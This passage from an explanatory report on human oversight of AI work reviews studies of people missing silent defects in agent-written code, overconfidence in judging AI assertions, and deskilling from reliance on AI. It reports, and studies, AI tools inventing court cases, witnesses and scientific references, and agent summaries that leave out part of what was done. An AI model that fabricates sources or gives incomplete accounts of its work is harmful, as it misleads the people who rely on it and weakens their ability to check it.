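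Some interviewees had decided not to check. One knew it was a bad habit and called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others realised only later that they had stopped checking. One started verifying things again after the AI cited an article that did not exist, and another said that when they were really busy, they might not notice they had stopped thinking. The interviews therefore suggest that people sometimes skip checks on purpose and sometimes stop checking without noticing. Like other self-reports, they can't show how common unnoticed lapses are.

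Several interviewees also stayed busy without evaluating anything. A long exchange with an agent could consist mostly of telling it that something had not worked and asking it to try again, which involved very little oversight.

### An experiment with silent defects

To find out what people do when nothing warns them of an error, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people write short Python programs with a coding agent. Participants were 19 to 35 years old and knew at least basic Python. Each did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct in one task, had a silent defect in another and failed visibly in the third.

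Every task came with automatic tests, which the code had to pass before participants could move on. Both the correct code and the code with a silent defect passed. The visibly faulty code failed, and a comment explained the problem. All participants were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

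Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). The total is 71 rather than 72 because one participant did nothing on their last task.

In one task, the program had to calculate what each member owed by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds as well. The table shows this code's results for some invented amounts.

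| What the user tries | Correct total | Total from the faulty code | Does it reveal the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of $40 | $40 | $40 | No |
| An approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $25 | $40 | $40 | No |
| An approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40 | $0 | $40 | Yes |

Rerunning an example that the faulty code already handles correctly doesn't reveal the defect. Testing a cancelled charge takes more thought, since the test comes from the task's requirements, but it also misses the defect because the code handles cancellations correctly. Testing a charge with an equal refund reveals it, because the member should owe nothing but the program still bills $40. To think of this test, a user has to consider what a refund is supposed to do. They could also find the mistake by reading the code.

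This was the easiest of the six silent defects, and nine of the 12 people who faced it fixed it. Only one in 12 fixed the hardest, which was in a program meant to merge overlapping classes in a timetable. The program also merged back-to-back classes, so a class ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00 became one long class. A user who tested it only with classes that clearly overlapped or were hours apart would have seen nothing wrong.

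### Where the checking failed

Dissanayake and colleagues used recordings, messages and test runs to trace how far people got with each silent defect. Participants saw the results of their first three programs before the second round, so the table also separates the two rounds.

| What the participant did | All cases (71) | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 65 | 33 | 32 |
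| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 | 10 | 18 |

The last row includes two defects that people fixed without a targeted check, at least one of them by reading and editing the code. People fixed 26 of the 30 defects in the row above.

People did some extra checking in more than nine cases out of ten, but the defect still went unfixed in 43 cases. A company that asked only whether its staff had checked the agent's work would have missed most of these failures. In 29 of them, people either made generic extra checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code (23 cases), or relied on the required tests alone (six cases). In five others, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another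 five, the evidence was on the screen but they didn't see what it meant, and in the last four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

Most failures therefore happened because people had not asked what specifically might be wrong. Doing the same kind of check more carefully would not have helped much. The office worker could reread her report for ten minutes without noticing that 4% should be 14%, because nothing else in the text contradicts the 4%. Comparing the figure with the survey would take her less than a minute.

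These counts depend partly on judgement. Two researchers independently classified a sample of the participants' messages and test runs and agreed on 75% of it, so some cases might belong to a different stage. The number of defects fixed is more certain.

### Feeling sure and being careful

After each task, participants rated their confidence that their program met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where participants failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 when participants had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. In the second, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

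If everyone handed in correct programs for the other two kinds of task, about 80% of all the programs were right, and an overall confidence rating of 4 out of 5 seems fair. But people were almost as confident about the wrong programs as about the right ones, so they could not use their confidence to decide which programs to check again. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments had a similar result.

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, and these ratings were more useful. They averaged 4.14 for silent defects that people caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Of the sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had checked more thoroughly on the task where they caught it. The ratings were much less useful for comparing people, because two people who checked equally thoroughly might rate themselves differently. Users may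 therefore learn more by asking whether they checked a result as carefully as they usually do than by asking whether they are sure of it.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairs, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent checking. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they caught the defect (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who measured oversight by keystrokes would therefore be misled. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart activity, but neither reliably predicted who would miss a defect.

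### Feedback, skill and a recent failure

People fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but were significantly better at recognising a defect in the second. They also seemed to choose more relevant checks in the second round, though that difference could be due to chance.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people learn to oversee agents through ordinary use. The participants had just seen their results, and one who had failed a task unexpectedly began to suspect a trap. They had also had more practice with the tasks and the software. Without a comparison group that did not see its results, we can't separate the effect of seeing results from the effect of practice.

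Programming skill seemed to help people fix the silent defects. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of them, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so users can apparently get used to handing over work without getting better at judging it.

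Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure made people more careful afterwards. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after the failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure briefly revives people's attention and that one success is enough to relax it again.

That may be true, but the evidence is thin. Only six people produced the 11 cases, and two more fixes would have raised their rate from 9% to 27%. People who had not yet met the visible failure in that round fixed about 39% of silent defects, so if the effect of a failure simply wore off, the rate should have returned to about that level, not dropped to 9%. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to chance, although it remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Across all the cases, people did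 equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure.

### Judging a line of code

Participants in that experiment had to decide for themselves what to check. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave people the smaller task of judging one AI-written assertion at a time. Each assertion stated something that must be true of the result for any input, unlike the assertions in the Delft students' tests. Some researchers hope that programmers can review such assertions instead of all the code an AI writes, which would take much less effort.

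Eighty-six Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, each judged whether ten assertions were correct. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately, but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

The largest gap was for a function that returns the items two lists share, in order and without repeats. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the answer should be a single 1. The incorrect assertion gave the answer as 1, 1, with the repeat left in. Only 10% of people noticed that it was wrong, while 92% accepted the correct version. For another function, people mostly rejected both the correct and incorrect versions. People may have judged assertions more by how they looked than by whether they were right.

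Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 assertions are wrong and that people judge them as accurately as they did in this study. They would catch about 25 of the wrong ones and miss the other 25, and they would also reject about 248 correct ones. The error rate would fall only from 5% of all assertions to 3.5% of those accepted, and nine in ten rejections would be mistakes. Real reviewers might behave differently when errors are rare, but they would need to be far more accurate for this kind of review to be a strong safeguard.

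People judged assertions no better when a plain-English comment explained what the assertion did, even if the comment was accurate. Comments that left out part of the assertion made people more confident than no comment did (4.25 compared with 3.99), and less accurate than exact comments did. The difference in accuracy was only just significant, and the researchers ran many tests, but it is still a reason to be wary of the short summaries that agents attach to their work.

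Ten other programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. They often looked for an example that would break the assertion, which is how a user would find the billing defect. But they mostly did this to confirm a suspicion they already had, so they were less likely to test a false assertion that aroused no suspicion. In 12 of the 50 judgements, people relied at least partly on a feeling that something was right or wrong, and seven of those judgements were mistaken.

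Neither general programming experience nor experience with Python, assertions or AI models predicted how well people did in the main experiment. This seems to conflict with *Looks Fine to Me*, where skilled programmers did better. Skill may matter more when people write and interpret their own tests than when they judge a single line in an online survey. But *Looks Fine to Me* had few people at either end of the skill scale, so the advantage it found could also be partly luck.

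Older GPT models wrote the assertions. Current models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make people any better at spotting the ones that remain. Kaufman and Murali deliberately chose plausible mistakes, so programmers would probably catch a larger share in a mixture that included obvious ones.

### Invented citations in court

Participants in these experiments had little to lose by being wrong. Lawyers risk their reputations and their clients' cases, and people who represent themselves risk their own cases, yet both groups have filed documents citing court decisions that an AI tool made up.

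*AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, plus a few in which AI use was suspected but not confirmed. It contained about 712 decisions in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

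An invented citation can look exactly like a real one. Cronkite News (2025) describes an appeal over Social Security benefits in which a judge found 12 of the 19 cited cases to be "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". Three of these cases don't exist, although their citations included case numbers and the initials of real judges. A lawyer can't discover this by rereading the brief, but looking up the citation reveals it almost at once, and free tools are available for this.

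In State v. Sandoval, a man serving a life sentence for murder appealed in New Mexico. His lawyer gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". The resulting brief contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist. In September 2026, the state's Supreme Court held the lawyer in contempt and fined him $5,000, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that he had admitted checking neither the facts nor the legal authorities before signing. The court also threw out all the briefs in the appeal and appointed a public defender.

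The lawyer almost certainly knew that a murder appeal mattered. He said he hadn't understood how often AI invents facts. If so, he misjudged the probability of an error (p), not the harm it could cause (L). This explanation serves his interests, and the justices were openly sceptical of it, but it fits how he described the summary he expected.

The database shows that people miss errors even when the stakes are high, but it can't show how often, because it doesn't count the filings in which people used AI and checked it properly, or the invented citations that no court noticed. Charlotin does not think there are that many cases, all things considered. The number per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, which Charlotin attributes mainly to better AI tools.

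AI tools that invent fewer cases may not make fewer errors overall. Hicks points out that AI can also cite a real case for a claim that isn't in it, or give up an argument the client needed. A citation lookup won't detect either mistake. Someone has to read the cited case, or know the client's situation well enough to notice that the argument is missing. As tools stop making errors that are easy to check for, the remaining errors may be the ones that take the most work to find.

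### Do people adjust their checking to the stakes?

There is some good evidence that users check results more closely when they need to. The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they did this, and most of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they looked more closely at requests to change or delete files. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, rewards for accuracy combined with feedback made people reject more wrong answers. Surveys by Lubars and Tan and by Wheeler and colleagues found no clear link between risk and willingness to delegate, but they covered what people would hand over, not how carefully they would check it afterwards.

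One participant in the programming experiment said the tasks did not seem worth more effort because they felt low-stakes. If others felt the same, some of the 43 failures may have been reasonable decisions to save effort. But people who knowingly skip a check should be unsure of the result, and most of these participants were not, so they seem to have believed they had done enough.

The evidence suggests that people respond to the size of a possible loss when they can see it, but are poor at judging whether a result is wrong and whether their check would reveal the error. Higher stakes may therefore lead them to spend more time on checks that can't find it. Many people who represent themselves in court care a great deal about the outcome but still cite invented cases in their filings, perhaps because they don't know how to look up a case.

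Users handing over low-risk work would therefore be sensible to decide in advance how much to check, while they can think about the stakes without being reassured by fluent prose or a passed test. They should also choose a check that would give a different answer if the result were wrong. The office worker could plan to compare three figures with the survey whenever a report will influence prices. This protects her less well when a task only looks harmless.

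### Studying errors that nobody planted

None of these studies compared how the same people check high-stakes and low-stakes work. The experiments used errors that researchers had planted or selected, and a third of the programs in *Looks Fine to Me* had a silent defect. Errors in real work may be rarer, which would give people less reason to stay alert. They may also be easier to notice, because the user knows the project.

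Researchers can study natural errors on a large scale when a computer can detect them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 cited works that don't exist. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of such errors. The audit avoids the main weakness of the court database because it covered papers whether or not anyone had complained about them.

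Researchers could do the same for court filings by taking a random sample, looking up every citation and comparing criminal appeals with disputes over small sums. Fewer invented citations in the criminal appeals would suggest that lawyers take more care when more is at stake. But it could also mean that they use AI less in those cases, so the researchers would need to know which filings AI had helped to write.

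A company could run a more decisive study with its own staff by randomly choosing which pieces of AI-assisted work get a second review before release and telling users in advance. Users would have more reason to be careful with work that nobody else would review. They would record how confident they were and what they had checked. Experts who could not see these answers would examine a random sample of the work in depth. The company would add to their findings any errors that customers or colleagues found over the following months.

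If users found more of the errors when no second review would follow, they would be successfully adjusting their oversight to the stakes. If they spent longer checking but found no more errors, they would need better ways of checking, because urging them to be careful would do little good. If they did neither, the company could not safely let them decide which results need a closer look.

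## Do people who hand over the work keep the skill to check it?

The office worker can check a chatbot's figures against the survey because she spent years writing such reports herself. A new colleague who has always had a chatbot write them may not know which survey question shows how many customers left. Someone who gives up control today may therefore be less able to take it back later.

This worry combines three claims. The new colleague may never learn to analyse a survey, the office worker may lose a skill she once had, and either of them may become less sure of their own reasoning even if it is as good as before. The evidence that people fail to learn is fairly good, the evidence that they lose skills is conflicting, and the evidence that they lose confidence is weak.

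### Learning something new with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 developers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. Half could use a chat assistant, built on GPT-4o, that would write the whole solution if they asked. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs, including a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. They then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

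People with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points (the paper gives 17). They were not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors in code), a skill users need to check AI output. Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one) and had to fix them themselves.

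Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts, and wrote and fixed the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
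| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then left all the code to it | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Asked it repeatedly to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These people averaged about 51%, which suggests that people without AI averaged about 66%. The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, so they learned about as much as those without AI. The 12 in the bottom three rows averaged 33%.

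The high scorers on the quiz all tried to understand the code. Time spent on the task doesn't explain the difference in scores. The people who kept asking the assistant to fix their code took the longest and learned the least, and people who retyped the assistant's code did no better than people who pasted it.

Random assignment supports the overall gap between the two halves, but not the ranking of the six approaches, because participants chose their own approach. Each approach had only two to seven people, and better programmers may be more inclined to ask about concepts. The participants also had little reason to learn Trio, since they received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as possible. Developers who needed the library for their jobs might have asked more questions. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm to learning than chat assistants, because writing a request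 at least makes people think about the task, but they did not test this.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) found a similar effect in school mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment covered nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school, over four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI.

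KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later test taken without it. A version that gave hints prevented this drop, but students who used it did only about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI, despite solving 127% more practice problems. A manager who judges a trainee by work done with AI could similarly overestimate what the trainee can do alone.

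Cramer (2026), in *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance*, describes an experiment in which people did worse on math problems after losing an assistant they had used for about ten minutes. The headline overstates this result, since doing worse on a few math problems is much narrower than impaired "brain performance". Ten minutes is very little time to lose a skill, so people may just have become less willing to struggle with a problem.

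In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. But the people who asked may have been the ones who found the puzzles hardest, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the two randomised trials.

### How much of the work the tool took over

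To study these effects in ordinary work, researchers need to know how much of a task someone handed over, not just whether they used AI. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, estimate this from recordings of people's screens, clicks and keystrokes. An AI model turns each recording into a list of steps, such as reading an error message or changing a page's layout. For every step that involved an AI tool, a model then estimates what steps an average person would have taken without it. If someone took n steps and would have needed m steps without AI, then

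offloading score = (m − n) ÷ m

Suppose the price report takes 20 steps by hand. The office worker asks a chatbot to do 18 of them in one request, then skims the report and sends it. She has taken 3 steps, so her score is (20 − 3) ÷ 20 = 0.85. If she instead takes 10 steps to read the survey, choose the figures and decide what to recommend, then makes two requests that each replace 5 steps of writing, she takes 12 steps and her score is (20 − 12) ÷ 20 = 0.40.

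The score counts every step equally, whether it is deciding what to recommend or adding page numbers, so two people with the same score may have kept very different amounts of control. The score also depends on a model's estimate of how an average person would work, though human raters found more than 85% of a sample of these estimates plausible.

Padmakumar and colleagues tried the score on 40 freelance developers who built small web applications with AI tools of their choice. Developers with a one-hour limit averaged 0.45, compared with 0.31 for those with four hours, and the one-hour group reused the tool's output directly more often. Both groups rated their cognitive load almost the same, so a questionnaire about effort would not have shown the difference.

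Afterwards, the developers answered ten questions about how their own program worked. Those with higher offloading scores gave slightly worse answers, but the correlation was only −0.145, so the score accounts for about 2% of the variation in understanding. With 40 people, that is consistent with no relationship. The correlation strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers left out a group who had relied on AI fairly heavily and still understood their programs well. But removing the people who contradict a trend almost always makes it look stronger, so the second figure is poor evidence that reliance harms understanding.

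The people they left out show that someone can hand over a lot of the work and still understand the result. Five of the 11 said they had used AI to build features they didn't know how to build themselves, and one described planning back and forth with the model. Padmakumar and colleagues consider high reliance appropriate when people use the tool to learn this way. The highest score in the group was 0.65. These developers resemble the two people in Shen and Tamkin's trial who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood. However, the standard for adequate understanding was low, an average mark equivalent to "partially correct".

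### Losing a skill one already has

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years of experience.

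| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before the tool arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

The share fell by 6 percentage points in examinations without AI (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who had become used to the tool were less motivated and focused without it.

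But AI was not the only thing that changed between the two periods the study compares. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program in January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggests that the heavier workload may have tired the doctors or left them less time. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

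Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest drops. That could happen without any loss of skill if their starting rates were unusually high by chance.

The last row of the table raises another doubt. Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection, yet these doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. The difference could be due to chance. It could also be because the patients had fewer adenomas in the second period or the doctors were rushed, either of which would lower detection rates both with and without AI.

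A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth in the bowel) of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
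|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That range excludes a drop as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, although the two studies counted different growths and the Polish estimate is uncertain. But the experienced doctors had gained nothing from the tool, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss.

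Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If AI did harm the Polish doctors' work, the effect may therefore be a habit that fades once the tool is gone. But the office worker, like the Polish doctors, still uses the tool. She writes an occasional report by hand and relies on a chatbot for the rest, so such a habit would have little chance to fade.

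According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one hospital for three years and found that longer use of AI did not reduce detection in examinations without it, though the research team included developers of the tool. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI. It suggests that the tool may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths, which would be a problem with attention during use rather than a loss of skill.

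*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, which is weak evidence that experts in general lose their skills. But the colonoscopy studies are a weak test of Bainbridge's argument that skill fades without use, because the doctors still did every examination themselves, and the Polish doctors did almost half of them without AI. A developer who leaves all the coding to an agent for two years gets far less practice.

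### Feeling less sure of one's own reasoning

People may keep a skill but stop trusting it. Baldeo's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Reliance and Executive Function Attenuation* (*Technology, Mind, and Behavior*, April 2026) surveyed 1,923 working adults. According to AfroTech's *Study Finds More Reliance on GenAI Is Linked to Lower Confidence*, Baldeo recruited them through professional networks, online forums, LinkedIn and direct invitations, so they may not represent workers in general.

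The link between reliance and low confidence does not show that AI makes people doubt themselves. People who already doubt themselves may turn to AI more often, or something else, such as a job change, could cause both. Suppose 100 people have just changed jobs and feel unsure, while another 100 have stayed in theirs and feel confident. If 80 of the newcomers and 20 of the others rely heavily on AI, then 80% of heavy users feel unsure, compared with 20% of light users, even though AI has not affected anyone's confidence.

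According to ID Quotient Advisory Group, Baldeo argues that AI may help most when people use it as a thought partner instead of a substitute for judgement. This fits the pattern in Shen and Tamkin's trial, but confident people may simply be more willing to argue with a chatbot.

Lower confidence can be appropriate. Someone who can't analyse a survey should doubt their own analysis. It becomes harmful when someone rightly suspects that a figure is wrong but accepts it because the chatbot seems more capable. Shaw and Nave found that access to a chatbot made people more confident in their answers. This doesn't contradict Baldeo, because someone can become more confident in a report while becoming less confident in their own objections to it.

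People may also feel that the work is no longer theirs. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), which Tec de Monterrey's *Generative AI* calls controversial, Kosmyna and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity (EEG) while 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest brain engagement and felt the least ownership of their essays. Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which they switched between ChatGPT and writing unaided, so any conclusion about lasting effects is very uncertain. A tool that saves effort would also be expected to reduce brain activity during the task, so the weaker engagement doesn't show that the writers had lost an ability.

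### Which skills does checking require?

Some skills may not be worth keeping. Few people regret that calculators have made them slower at long division. *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a theoretical review which concludes that handing over mental tasks can erode specific learned skills, but that basic cognitive abilities are probably more resilient. If this is right, people need to decide which learned skills they can do without.

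Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because remembering exact syntax matters less when an AI tool can correct it. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, the skills people need to judge code they didn't write. The same distinction applies to the price report.

| Skill | Does the office worker need it to check the report? |
|---|---|
| Writing smooth paragraphs | No, because she only has to understand the text |
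| Calculating percentages by hand | No, because a spreadsheet can do it independently of the chatbot |
| Knowing what the survey asked and where the answers are | Yes, because otherwise she can't look up the figure |
| Having a rough idea of how many customers usually leave | Yes, because this is what makes 4% look odd |
| Judging what the figures imply for prices | Yes, because a recommendation can be wrong even if every figure is right |

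Checking work mostly requires knowing the subject rather than being fluent at producing the work. This fits the earlier evidence that people who knew the subject succeeded more often with Claude Code, and that skilled programmers seemed to fix more silent defects.

People may learn to check work by doing it. The developers without AI became better at debugging by making mistakes and fixing them. The office worker knows roughly how many customers leave because she has read so many surveys. People might be able to practise checking directly, for example by searching finished reports for planted errors, but none of these studies tested whether this works as well as doing the work.

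A company also doesn't need every employee to have every skill, as long as enough of them can check the work. That may be sensible for now, but today's experts learned by doing the work themselves, and the people who eventually replace them may not have.

Even if a tool does better than people do, someone has to be able to tell whether it still works. Allan Tucker, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, imagines someone asking "who cares" about doctors' skills as long as AI finds more cancer. He answers that a biased tool without supervision could make its own mistakes on a massive scale. Catherine Menon adds that a cyber-attack could make the tool suddenly unavailable. A patient who needs a diagnosis may not be able to wait for it to come back, though an office can usually manage a day without its chatbot.

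### Following people for longer

The question is still open, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), because experiments can test what people have learned only on a small scale, and records of AI use, which cover huge numbers of people, don't show whether they are learning. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) also finds a particular need for long-term studies of adults and professionals.

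*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a longer and larger study than most, followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice linked to AI was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those connected with two elite contests. The study suggests that successful competitors use AI to add to their practice instead of replacing it. However, nobody assigned them to use AI this way, and they may have improved for other reasons.

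A decisive study would follow several hundred new employees and several hundred experienced ones for at least two years. Keeping one group away from AI for that long would be hard. METR struggled to find developers who would work without it, and in two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Researchers could instead let everyone use AI and randomly assign each person to use it as they like, to question it about every result, or to work without it one day a week.

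Every few months, everyone would take two supervised tests without AI. In one they would do a typical task by hand, and in the other they would look for planted errors in finished work. Before learning their scores, they would say how confident they were. At the end, they would work without AI for a month and take both tests again, to distinguish a lost skill from a habit that quickly fades.

If new employees who used AI as they liked became worse at finding errors than those in the other groups, companies would have reason to limit delegation during training. If experienced employees got worse but recovered within the month, occasional work by hand would probably be enough to protect their skills. If people got worse at doing the task but remained as good at finding errors in it, they could stop trying to maintain their skill at doing it.
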